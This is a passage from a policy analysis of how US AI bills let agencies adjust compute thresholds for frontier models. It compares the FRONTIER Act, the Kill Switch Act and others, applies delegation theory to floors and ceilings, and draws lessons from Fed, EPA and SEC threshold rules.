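Raising the threshold could still be justified, because Epoch AI's median forecast is 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and most of them may be harmless. An official who could only raise the threshold could exempt those models but could never extend the law to small developers. Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow", which suggests that the sponsors worried more about overreach than about a threshold that missed dangerous models.

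The bill does little to guard against pressure from companies that want a higher threshold. It has no ceiling, so the Under Secretary could raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 in one step if the reasons met the criteria and survived any legal challenge. The Senate also wouldn't vote on the Under Secretary's appointment, whereas S. 5616 would have required the Senate to confirm the head of its new office.

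At least every two years, the Under Secretary has to review the thresholds, decide "whether an increase is warranted", and publish the decision and its basis on a Commerce Department website. Because the required decision concerns only increases, an official who concluded that a threshold was too high would have no duty to publish that conclusion, and Congress might not learn of it. The section on thresholds doesn't require a report to Congress, although agencies' general duty to send Congress their final rules would still apply.

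An increase takes effect at least 180 days after the Under Secretary publishes the final rule, and it applies only to duties that arise after it takes effect. Until then, a company that the increase will exempt must still report a serious incident. The delay follows ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, so even an uncontested increase would probably take around a year and a half.

The bill is less clear on whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase. Suppose a rule raises the threshold to 10^27 and the next Under Secretary wants to return it to 10^26. On one reading, this would be a decrease, which the bill doesn't authorize, so the threshold could only rise. On another, an agency that may adopt a rule may normally repeal it, and repeal would restore the number that Congress chose. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

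Changes to the threshold would matter more because the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it has in mind. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, a company whose largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations would have no federal duties under the bill. It might have no state duties of this kind either, depending on how courts read the bar.

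The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, 2026, and to the Science Committee for the parts within that committee's jurisdiction. According to Saxena, Obernolte said at an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. He also said that Congress could combine the bill with the rest of the package in time for a floor vote in December.

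### Powers with no numerical limit

Two other House bills from 2026 would let an agency move the compute threshold in either direction. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, from Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues, would make companies disclose information about their models' training data, risks and test results. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could change the threshold by rule "as the Commission considers appropriate". It would have to consult three officials, from the Commerce Department, that department's standards institute and the White House science office, but wouldn't need their agreement.

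Here a mistake about the number would matter less in one direction. The bill covers a company if its model meets any one of four tests:

- it performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk;
- it has more than 10 million users a month;
- users download it more than 10 million times a month;
- its training took more than 10^26 operations.

If a captured FTC raised the compute threshold to 10^28, a popular chatbot would still be covered because of its number of users. Lowering the threshold would cover every model above the new level, even one that passed no other test. SB 1047 worked the opposite way, because a model had to pass two tests at once to be covered. But the FTC could also raise the limits on users and downloads, so it could weaken three of the four tests.

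The bill requires disclosure, so letting the agency change the threshold freely carries less risk than it would in S. 2938, where the threshold determines whether a company may release its product. But legislators haven't consistently given agencies less freedom when the duties are heavier. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu, would impose heavy duties and still let the agency change the threshold freely. It would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. A company that violated such an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

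Lieu's bill sets its compute threshold in dollars rather than FLOP. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. As with SB 1047, the amount of computation that $100 million buys will grow as prices fall. SB 1047 used prices at the start of training, so a model's status would have stayed the same, but Lieu's bill uses the "prevailing" price, as the Secretary determines it, without specifying a date. A system could therefore be covered at release and exempt two years later because the same computation had become cheaper.

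The Secretary could correct for this. The bill requires the Secretary, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in national security. The bill sets no numerical limits on these updates, and the Secretary could apparently replace the cost test with a compute threshold. The only firm limit is that the Secretary cannot remove the exemption for companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

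The schedule looks unrealistic because White House review alone could use up most of the first 90 days. The Secretary would probably have to either skip the comment period for good cause or miss the deadline. The annual update also seems compulsory, even in a year when nothing needs to change. Under S. 5616, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce only had to recommend changes "if any".

### Other ways to define coverage

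Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, has no compute threshold to change because it defines a frontier model by what it can do. The law firm King & Spalding contrasts this definition with a fixed compute threshold in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. According to PolicyRisk's summary (2026), developers would have to register their frontier models and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The government could test a model but couldn't block its release.

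The definition lists capabilities and has no number for an agency to raise or lower. Better algorithms also don't make it outdated in the way they do a compute threshold. But somebody has to judge whether a model has the listed capabilities. A company that wanted to avoid the law would dispute test results instead of lobbying for a higher threshold, and it would often know more about its model than the government.

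A bill can also define what it covers by reference to limits that an agency already controls. S. 5616 defined the computer chips it covered by their classification numbers on the US export control list, such as 3A090, an entry for advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department maintains that list and changes its performance limits. If courts had read the bill as referring to the current version of the list, Commerce could have changed which chips the law covered by amending its export rules, without sending Congress a recommendation.

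The same bill fixed its other two thresholds at 10^26 operations for a model and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second for a data center. A data center with the minimum capacity, running at full speed, would reach the model threshold in about 12 days. Congress would have had to pass a law to change either number. The same definitions section would therefore have given the agency no direct control over the thresholds for models and data centers, but possibly a great deal over the one for chips.

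### The measures compared

In the table, "either" means the threshold may go up or down. Only the FRONTIER Act's text limits the direction of change. No measure sets a numerical floor or ceiling for the agency, although SB 1047's cost test would have worked somewhat like a floor that rose as computation became cheaper.

| Measure | Status | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
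| S. 5616 | Expired | Congress | Either | New statute, with advice from Commerce at least every two years |
| California SB 53 | In force | State legislature | Either | New statute, with yearly advice from 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Congress | Either | New statute, with yearly advice from 2028; duties expire after three years |
| S. 2938 | Introduced 2025 | Energy Secretary and Congress together | Either | Rule, then an enacted joint resolution of approval |
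| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | State agency for compute, legislature for cost | Either, but the cost test limits the effect of lowering | Agency regulation for compute, new statute for cost |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Either | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block within three to six months |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 2026 | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Rule, then a delay of at least 180 days |
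| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Introduced 2026 | FTC | Either | Rule, after consulting three officials |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed 2026 | Homeland Security Secretary | Either (a cost in dollars) | Rule within 90 days, then every year |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Introduced 2026 | No compute threshold | None | None |

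## How do a floor and a ceiling work, and how far apart should they be?

None of the main AI laws and bills sets a floor and a ceiling, so nobody knows from experience how well they would work for a compute threshold. But economists have studied the general problem since the 1970s, and Congress has put numerical limits on agencies in banking and environmental law.

In the economists' version, a "principal" hands a decision to an "agent" who knows more about the facts but wants a somewhat different outcome. The principal can't pay the agent to choose what the principal wants, and can only decide in advance which choices to allow. This describes Congress and an agency fairly well. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) calls the model a prominent tool in research on how legislatures control agencies.

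### The best ceiling

Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977. In his simplest case, the right threshold, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agency learns x before it sets the threshold, but Congress doesn't. The agency would always like to set the threshold at x + b, which is too high by a fixed bias, b. Congress's loss is the square of the gap between x and the threshold the agency sets, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

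If the agency may choose freely, it always sets the threshold at x + b, so the loss is b². If Congress fixes the threshold at the midpoint, the error ranges from zero to 1/2, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose Congress sets a ceiling, c. When x is below c − b, the agency gets what it wants and the loss is b². When x is higher, the agency settles for c, and the loss is (c − x)². The average over all values of x is

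L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

If Congress raises c slightly, the loss changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)². The b² term comes from cases where the ceiling is already above the right number, so raising it does harm. The (1 − c)² term comes from cases where the ceiling is below the right number, so raising it helps. These effects balance when 1 − c = b, so the best ceiling is 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3.

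The same answer comes from looking only at the cases where the ceiling constrains the agency. A ceiling of 1 − b does so whenever x is between 1 − 2b and 1, and the midpoint of that range is 1 − b. So the best ceiling is the number Congress would pick itself if it knew only that the agency wanted to go at least that high. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same condition for a wider class of cases, including many where some values of x are likelier than others.

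In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009), Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues prove that no other rule does better in Holmström's simplest case, not even one that forbids some middle numbers or decides partly by lottery. They credit Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano with the earlier proof for rules without a lottery.

A larger bias calls for a lower ceiling. At b = 1/2 the ceiling is at the midpoint, and the agency always chooses it because it wants at least that much whatever the facts are. Congress could fix the number at the midpoint and get the same result. The formula is consistent with this, since b² − 4b³/3 equals 1/12 when b is 1/2. For any larger bias, a fixed midpoint is still the best rule.

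### Adding a floor

An agency could also prefer a threshold that is too low, for example because it wants to oversee more companies. The same calculation then applies with the directions reversed, and the best limit is a floor at b.

If Congress doesn't know which way the agency leans, it can set both a floor at b and a ceiling at 1 − b. The floor never affects an agency that leans upward, because that agency never wants a number below b. The ceiling likewise never affects an agency that leans downward, which never wants a number above 1 − b. Using both limits therefore gives the same loss as the best single limit in either case, b² − 4b³/3, so Congress doesn't have to estimate which kind of agency is more likely.

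For AI, suppose the right threshold could be anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, with every point on a logarithmic scale equally likely. This range spans two orders of magnitude, so a bias of b = 0.2 is 0.4 of an order of magnitude. An agency with that bias wants a threshold about 2.5 times too high or too low. The best band runs from 10^25.4 to 10^26.6, or about 2.5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The next table repeats the calculation for other biases. The losses are in squared orders of magnitude, so they equal the earlier formulas multiplied by four. A threshold fixed at 10^26 has a loss of 0.333 in every row.

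| Bias (b) | The agency wants a threshold wrong by a factor of | Best band, in FLOP | Loss with the band | Loss with full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^26 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.0 × 10^26 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.216 | 0.360 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.299 | 0.640 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10^26 only | 0.333 | 1.000 |

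At a bias of b = 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the loss) is a factor of 2.2 with the band, 2.5 with full delegation and 3.8 with the fixed number. Most of the improvement over the fixed number comes from letting the agency choose at all, and the band adds a little more. When the bias is above about 0.29, full delegation is worse than a fixed number, and the band's advantage over full delegation is much larger.

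A band doesn't stop ordinary bias. If the right threshold is 3.2 × 10^25 and the agency is biased upward, it sets 7.9 × 10^25, well inside the band. If the right threshold is 10^27, the same agency would choose 2.5 × 10^27, but the ceiling holds it to 4 × 10^26, which is too low. Congress accepts that error in exchange for preventing others. To correct the agency's everyday choices, Congress needs something else, such as requiring the agency to publish its reasons or reviewing the choices itself.

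Congress can't measure b, but a wrong guess adds little to the loss. If Congress designs the band for b = 0.2 and the true bias is 0.3, the loss is 0.227, compared with 0.216 for the best possible band and 0.36 for full delegation. If the true bias is only 0.1 and the agency leans upward, the ceiling alone gives the same loss as full delegation, 0.040. But the floor of 0.2 blocks some low numbers that the agency would rightly prefer, which raises the loss with the full band to 0.045. So a moderate band prevents a large loss if the bias is high and adds little if it is low, at least while the facts stay as Congress expected.

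### Gaps, surprises and the cost of finding out

The band depends on the assumption that every threshold is equally likely to be right. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, shows how the answer can change when only two are possible. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers make a certain breakthrough. The right threshold is 6.3 × 10^25 if they do and 6.3 × 10^26 otherwise, but the agency always wants a threshold 1.6 times the right one. If Congress permits only those two numbers, the agency picks the right one every time, because it is closer to what the agency wants. With only a ceiling, the agency would respond to the breakthrough by setting 10^26 instead of 6.3 × 10^25.

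This example is relevant to AI because progress in algorithms has come partly in jumps. Anesi and Seidmann find that when there is a limited number of equally likely answers, the best rule is a list of separate numbers, spaced so that the agency can't settle on a convenient compromise. As the number of possible answers grows, the list becomes Holmström's continuous range. Thresholds in AI law are usually powers of ten, so a clause allowing only 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 would be easy to write. It would also prevent small concessions to particular companies.

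The bias may also vary with the facts. Ball and Gao explain that Melumad and Shibano found a continuous range best when the bias varied little, and a choice between two numbers best when it varied a lot. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows more generally that a range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

Congress may have no idea how likely each threshold is to be the right one. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares rules by their worst result. It finds that when b is at most one half, no fixed set of permitted choices beats full delegation, because any rule that lets the agency respond to the facts exposes Congress to the full bias in at least one case. The band does equally well on this measure, since its largest error is also b, whether the agency gets its way or the right number lies above the ceiling. Congress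 can have the band's better average without a larger error in the worst case.

He and colleagues find a rule with a better worst case, but it chooses the permitted range by lottery. At b = 0.2, their formula puts the improvement at less than 2 percent. Jia also recommends a lottery when Congress knows what the right number is on average but nothing else about the odds, but concedes that lotteries over legal limits are uncommon.

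Holmström also assumes that the agency knows the right number, but a real agency has to pay people to find it. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent chooses how much effort to spend on learning the facts, and an agent with little control over the decision has little reason to make the effort. Ball and Gao find that when the agent's bias is small, the best rule combines a ceiling with a gap around the number the agent would choose without research. Gerardi and Monzón study an agent whose hidden effort changes the facts themselves, and find that the best rule is still a floor, a ceiling, both, or a gap.

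A statute that barred the agency from choosing the most likely answer would be hard to defend. But a very narrow band has the problem Ball and Gao describe. If the agency can only set the threshold between 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, it is unlikely to hire a team of engineers to find the best number.

Squared error also treats a threshold that is too high as no more harmful than one that is too low, and Congress may disagree. Suppose missing dangerous models is four times as harmful as covering harmless ones, and the agency is biased toward a higher threshold. Repeating the derivation with that weight gives a ceiling of 1 − 2b instead of 1 − b. At b = 0.2, the ceiling falls from 4 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26. The relative weight of the two errors is a political judgment, and it can move the ceiling as much as the agency's bias does.

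### How long a band lasts

The most serious omission is time. Holmström's agency makes one decision, but a compute threshold has to stay useful for years while AI changes around it. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, call this problem political drift, in which a law stays the same but its effects change. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics* gives the example of the tax break for "carried interest", which was meant for small business people and real estate developers but ended up benefiting private equity managers. Callander and Krehbiel argue that agency discretion, combined with a legislature that needs a supermajority to act, can reduce the damage from drift.

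A band allows for drift only until the right threshold reaches the floor or ceiling. If 10^26 is exactly right on the day a law takes effect, the band's useful life is the distance from 10^26 to the floor or ceiling, divided by the yearly rate of change. The rates below are estimates of the same technical progress that moves the right threshold down or up, depending on the law's aim.

| What the law tries to follow | Change in the right threshold each year | Limit it reaches first | Life of a band from 10^25 to 10^27 | Life of a band from 2.5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 |
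|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability, slower progress | Falls 3x | Floor | 25 months | 15 months |
| A fixed capability, faster progress | Falls 6x | Floor | 15 months | 9 months |
| A fixed capability, best algorithms | Falls 9x | Floor | 13 months | 8 months |
| The largest training runs | Rises 5x | Ceiling | 17 months | 10 months |

A band of one order of magnitude each way lasts only one to two years. An agency that needed a year to issue a rule might change the threshold once before it reached the band's limit. The band that was best in Holmström's model could become too narrow before the first rule took effect. These figures are a little optimistic, because legislators choose the numbers months or years before a bill becomes law.

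After that, the threshold is effectively fixed, and the error grows every year. For a law aimed at the largest training runs, a threshold stuck at its ceiling would be about 25 times too low two years later.

If Congress made the band wide enough to last five years at these rates, the band would protect against neither overreach nor capture. The floor would have to be somewhere between 2 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the ceiling about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. An agency with that much room could regulate models far weaker than today's chatbots or exempt every model in existence.

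The alternative is to let the floor and ceiling move over time. In Holmström's model, if all the possible right answers shift by some amount, the best floor and ceiling shift by the same amount. A statute aimed at a fixed danger could provide that "on each anniversary of enactment, the floor and ceiling are reduced to one-sixth of their previous levels." The agency would still choose the threshold, but from a range that kept up with expected progress.

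If the floor and ceiling move on a schedule, the right threshold drifts toward one of them only when the predicted rate is wrong. Suppose the law assumes that the right threshold falls sixfold each year, and initially sets the floor and ceiling one order of magnitude below and above it. If the true rate is threefold, the band falls too fast and the right threshold reaches the ceiling after 3.3 years, while at a true rate of ninefold it reaches the floor after 5.7 years. Estimates of the growth of training runs are closer together, at fourfold to fivefold a year, and an error of that size would take about ten years to shift the right threshold by an order of magnitude relative to the band.

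So one order of magnitude on each side is a reasonable width for a band that moves, but too narrow for a fixed one. An extra margin for the agency's bias hardly matters by comparison, because the static model narrows the band by only a few tenths of an order of magnitude at each end, about as much as the technology can change in six months.

If training runs stopped growing while the law kept multiplying both limits by five, the floor would pass 10^26 in about 17 months, and the agency would have to raise a threshold that needed no change. Congress could avoid this by moving only one limit. A law aimed at a fixed danger would lower the floor every year and leave the ceiling in place, so the agency could follow the trend if it continued and keep the old threshold if it didn't. But the band would widen every year, giving more room to an agency that wanted to regulate too many models.

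A limit that adjusts automatically also has to track the right quantity. The cost test in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have acted as a floor that rose as computation became cheaper, even when better algorithms justified a lower threshold.

### Reserve requirements and an emergency exit

For most of its history, the Federal Reserve has had a band for reserve requirements. A reserve requirement is the share of its deposits that a bank must keep as cash or in an account at the Fed. The Banking Act of 1935 let the Fed's Board set these requirements anywhere from their existing level to twice that level. By May 1937 the Board had reached the ceiling, having raised the requirement on checking deposits at New York and Chicago banks from 13 to 26 percent in less than a year. A recession began that month, and economists still argue about how much the increase contributed to it.

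The ceiling kept the Board from going any further, but it didn't prevent a sharp change inside the band. A compute threshold could have the same problem. With a band from 10^25 to 10^27, an agency could change the threshold a hundredfold in a single rule.

In 1980, Congress set a new band for the reserve ratio on checking deposits above a certain amount. The ratio would start at 12 percent, and the Federal Reserve Board could set it anywhere from 8 to 14 percent. The Board changed it only once within that band, lowering it to 10 percent in 1992. A 2006 law removed the floor starting in 2011, and during the financial crisis Congress moved that date up to 2008. The Board cut the ratio to zero in March 2020.

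The 8 percent floor lasted 28 years without causing much trouble, but it would have blocked the 2020 cut if Congress hadn't removed it first. It lasted so long partly because the Fed came to rely on other ways of controlling interest rates. A floor on a compute threshold can't be expected to last as long, since the amount of computation that matters can change tenfold in about a year.

The more useful part of the 1980 law for AI may be its emergency provision. If at least five of the Board's seven members find that extraordinary circumstances require it, the Board can set reserve requirements outside the band for up to 180 days. It must first consult the relevant committees of Congress, and then promptly send Congress a report with its reasons. Each renewal needs five votes and can last another 180 days.

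These conditions make leaving the band possible but inconvenient. Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov (2009) provide some theoretical support for this approach. They study a principal who can attach wasteful tasks, such as paperwork, to certain choices, and find that the best arrangement can include such tasks. An agency that has to do extra work to use an option will save it for cases where it matters. The Fed's report also gives Congress useful information, so the work isn't wasted.

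An exit would be most valuable just after a breakthrough. Suppose the floor is 10^25 FLOP and researchers discover that a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP can help design a weapon. An agency with a 180-day exit could cover such models immediately and give Congress time to lower the floor. The case for an exit above the ceiling is weaker. A company with a harmless model above the ceiling may face unnecessary costs, but it can usually wait for Congress to raise the ceiling, unless the law bars it from releasing the model.

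The Commerce Department has one Secretary instead of a board, so the Fed's five-vote requirement would need a substitute, such as the written agreement of a second department. Repeated renewals could make the exit permanent. Congress could limit the number of renewals, but then coverage might end while the danger remained.

### The bank rules and Silicon Valley Bank

A band limits what an agency may do but doesn't require it to act, as the rules for midsize banks showed. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter rules for banking companies with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised that threshold to $250 billion. It also let the Fed apply the stricter rules to companies between $100 billion and $250 billion, by regulation or by order, if it found the rules appropriate for financial stability or for the company's safety.

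In effect, the law set a floor of $100 billion and a starting point of $250 billion. The Fed had to justify applying any of the stricter rules to a company between those amounts, but it needed no finding to leave the company exempt. In 2019 it kept some of those rules for companies in that range and relaxed others.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later, so it grew through most of the range under the lighter rules. It failed in March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw their money faster than it could pay them. The next month, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own review. It attributed the failure first to the bank's managers, but also found that the 2019 changes and a less assertive style of supervision had made the problem worse. The review estimated that under the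 earlier liquidity rule, the company would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short the following February.

The review said that stricter rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, but it didn't claim they would have saved it. Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, rejected the criticism. But the Fed clearly had the power to apply stricter rules to the company, so a lower floor or a wider band would have made no difference.

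If Congress gives an agency a range for a compute threshold, it also has to decide where in the range the threshold starts. In practice, that choice may matter more than the range's exact width, because an agency that is captured, understaffed or undecided leaves the threshold where it is. Suppose the range is 10^25 to 10^27. If the threshold starts at 10^27 and the agency doesn't move it, most AI models stay exempt. Starting at 10^25 would keep models above that level covered and give companies a reason to supply the evidence needed to raise the threshold. Holmström's model has no starting point because its agency always acts.

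### A limit stated as a share

Congress can also require a revised threshold to achieve a certain result, instead of setting a floor or ceiling on the number. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires factories and other facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals. A facility must report a chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can change these thresholds, but the reports must still cover a "substantial majority" of the chemical's total releases at facilities subject to the law.

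This works like a ceiling that adjusts automatically. If many small facilities begin to use a chemical, the highest threshold that still captures most releases falls without a new statute. The requirement doesn't limit lowering a threshold, because a lower threshold only brings in more reports. In 1999 the EPA cut the thresholds to 100 pounds or less for certain chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things.

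The test proved weaker in the other direction. In December 2006, the EPA let more facilities use a short form that named a chemical but gave no quantities. Previously, a facility could use the form if its releases and other waste totaled no more than 500 pounds of the chemical a year. The new rule raised that limit to 5,000 pounds for most chemicals, if releases were no more than 2,000 pounds. The EPA argued that the full reports would still cover about 99 percent of all releases by weight.

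The GAO objected that the national total hid the effect on particular places. A release that barely changes the national total may be the only one in a town. The GAO estimated that more than 3,500 facilities could stop reporting quantities for at least one chemical. New York and several other states sued. Congress canceled the rule in a spending bill in March 2009, a little over two years after the EPA issued it.

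A similar clause for AI could provide that "a revised threshold must still cover a substantial majority of the computation used to train AI models." It would have the same weakness, because a few very large training runs account for much of the total. Suppose companies train one model with 10^27 FLOP and ten others with 5 × 10^25 each. A threshold of 10^26 would cover two-thirds of the computation but only one of the eleven models. Even if one of the other ten were dangerous, the agency could exempt it and still meet the test.

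Counting models instead of computation would treat a minor model the same as a leading one. For a law aimed at a fixed danger, the best limit would require the threshold to cover a set share of the models that fail a safety test, such as 90 percent of those that give substantial help with building a biological weapon. The limit would then adjust automatically as algorithms improve, because the agency would have to lower the threshold whenever smaller models began to fail the test. The agency would have to test a sample of models below the threshold to know whether it was complying, and the law would have to require developers to hand those models over.

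## What happens when an agency may only raise the threshold, or only lower it?

Under one-way authority, the threshold starts at one end of the range the agency may choose from. If a law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, that number is the ceiling when the agency may only lower it and the floor when the agency may only raise it. Congress doesn't have to choose a separate starting point, but it has to predict correctly which way the threshold will need to move.

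Congress has given agencies this kind of power over stock reporting, bank regulation and household appliances, so there is some experience to learn from.

### Can the agency go back?

A one-sided clause that only allows lowering requires the new threshold to be no higher than the number in the statute, while a lower-only ratchet requires it to be no higher than the threshold now in force. The first time an agency uses either power, the threshold in force is still the statutory number, so both clauses allow the same changes. They differ only once the agency has lowered the threshold and wants to raise it again. The one-sided clause lets the agency go back up as far as the statutory number, but the ratchet doesn't allow any increase.

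A ratchet turns temporary errors into lasting ones. Suppose the right threshold stays at 10^26 for three years, and each year the agency makes a fresh estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two. With one-sided authority, the agency adopts 5 × 10^25 after a low estimate and returns to 10^26 after a high one, so the threshold is too low about half the time. With a ratchet, the threshold stays at 5 × 10^25 after the first low estimate, so by the third year there is a seven in eight chance that it is too low.

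An agency that foresees this will hesitate to act. Suppose it suspects that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are dangerous and expects to know for certain in a year. Leaving dangerous models uncovered does 4 units of harm a year, and covering harmless ones does 1 unit. Let p be the probability that the models are dangerous.

If the agency can raise the threshold again later, the expected loss is 4p from waiting and 1 − p from lowering the threshold now, so it should lower the threshold if p is above 20 percent. If it can't, and Congress would take five years to fix a mistake, the expected loss from lowering the threshold rises to 5(1 − p), and p has to be above 56 percent. For any probability between those two figures, a sensible agency would lower the threshold now if it could reverse the decision, but under the ratchet it would wait a year and leave open what may be a gap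 in the law. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974, writing about building on wild land, that waiting to learn more has value when a decision can't be undone.

The calculation assumes that the agency cares about being wrong. An official who wants to exempt a favored company or bind the next administration will see permanence as an advantage. A ratchet therefore restrains a careful agency more than a captured one. A raise-only ratchet would be especially risky, because one compliant official could exempt a group of models and no successor could lower the threshold to cover them again.

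Congress can avoid a ratchet by naming a fixed number in the clause. "The Secretary may set the threshold at any number at or above 10^26" plainly allows the Secretary to raise the threshold and later return it to 10^26. The FRONTIER Act's "may by regulation increase" doesn't make clear whether the increase is measured from the statutory number or the current one, so it's uncertain whether an increase could be reversed.

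### The SEC's lower-only power

Section 13(f) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1975, requires investment managers such as mutual fund companies and hedge funds to report their US stock holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter on a public form, Form 13F. The duty applies to managers with at least $100 million in these stocks, "or such lesser amount (but in no case less than $10,000,000)" as the SEC chooses. The SEC can therefore set the threshold anywhere from $10 million to $100 million, and can raise it again after lowering it.

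The SEC's *Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* (2020) says the Senate expected the $100 million threshold to cover about 300 managers, who accounted for about 75 percent of institutional stock holdings by value. The SEC had told senators that it would consider the burden on smaller managers before lowering the threshold, so the senators seem to have had a reduction in mind.

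The SEC never lowered the threshold, but inflation and the growth of the stock market had much the same effect. By the end of 2018, 5,089 managers were filing, about 17 times the original number. Adjusted for consumer prices, $100 million was worth only what $22 million had been in 1975. As a share of the stock market, it had shrunk by a factor of almost 36.

In July 2020 the SEC proposed to raise the threshold to $3.5 billion. Its staff had tried four ways of restating the 1975 figure:

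| What the restated number follows | $100 million restated for 2018 | Rounded threshold | Managers who would stop filing | Value of holdings still reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices (PCE index) | $358 million | $400 million | 57% | 98.1% |
| Consumer prices (CPI) | $453 million | $500 million | 63% | 97.6% |
| Total value of US stocks | $3.57 billion | $3.5 billion | 89% | 90.8% |
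| Investment returns on US stocks | $9.33 billion | $9.5 billion | about 94% | about 85% |

The SEC chose the total value of US stocks because it thought Congress wanted reports from managers who were large relative to the market. The change would have freed 4,539 managers from reporting and saved each an estimated $15,000 to $30,000 a year.

People may agree that a number is out of date but disagree about how to update it. The table's four figures are all supposed to represent the same $100 million, yet the highest is 26 times the lowest. A compute threshold has the same problem, because tracking the danger and tracking the size of training runs would move it in opposite directions.

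The proposal also needed a legal basis, since the statute appears to let the SEC only lower the threshold. The SEC first cited the statute itself, which it described as authorizing a threshold "of at least $100,000,000 or such lesser amount". Crigger (2020) explained in *Legal Questions Circle SEC’s 13F Plan* that the shortened quotation makes "at least" seem to describe the threshold the SEC may set. In the full sentence, the phrase describes the holdings that make a manager file.

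The SEC also cited a 1975 Senate committee report that said it would have authority to "raise or lower" the number, but the committee was discussing a different text from the one Congress enacted. The law professor Alexander Platt traced the drafting history in *The SEC’s Proposal To Raise The § 13(f) Reporting Threshold* and found that the Senate's bill had referred to $100 million "or such other amount". The House replaced "other" with "lesser", and Congress enacted the House's wording. The history the SEC relied on therefore suggests that Congress considered a two-way power and rejected it.

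Finally, the SEC noted that it may exempt any "class of managers" from reporting. If managers with less than $3.5 billion count as a class, exempting them would have the same effect as raising the threshold. Allison Herren Lee, an SEC commissioner, objected that this would "rewrite the statute to reflect the opposite meaning from its plain language." According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Move Could Cause 90% Drop in Investment Managers Reporting Quarterly Holdings* (2020), Lee also warned that the public would no longer be able to see portfolios worth $2.3 trillion, and she thought the SEC had exaggerated the savings.

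Analysts at Goldman Sachs counted 2,238 letters against the proposal and 24 in favor, according to Gulf Times' *Hedge funds shot at keeping stock investments secret*. Public companies wanted to know who owned their shares, partly to prepare for activist investors. Even the two main lobbying groups for hedge funds doubted the SEC's estimate of the savings. The CFA Institute (2020), an association of investment professionals, questioned both the agency's authority and the loss of transparency.

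Some opponents had once wanted a higher threshold. In 2003, the Consumer Federation of America signed a letter suggesting that the threshold would exceed $1 billion if it still reflected a manager's effect on the market. The SEC cited that letter to support its plan. The federation's *CFA Comment Opposing SEC 13F Proposal* (2020) expressed "strong opposition" and complained that the agency was relying on a few sentences from 17 years earlier.

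In late October 2020, Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds’ Shot at Stock Secrecy Fades as SEC Drops Revamp* (2020), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the SEC was shelving the plan. The agency didn't confirm this, but it still called the threshold "outdated". No court ruled on the SEC's authority.

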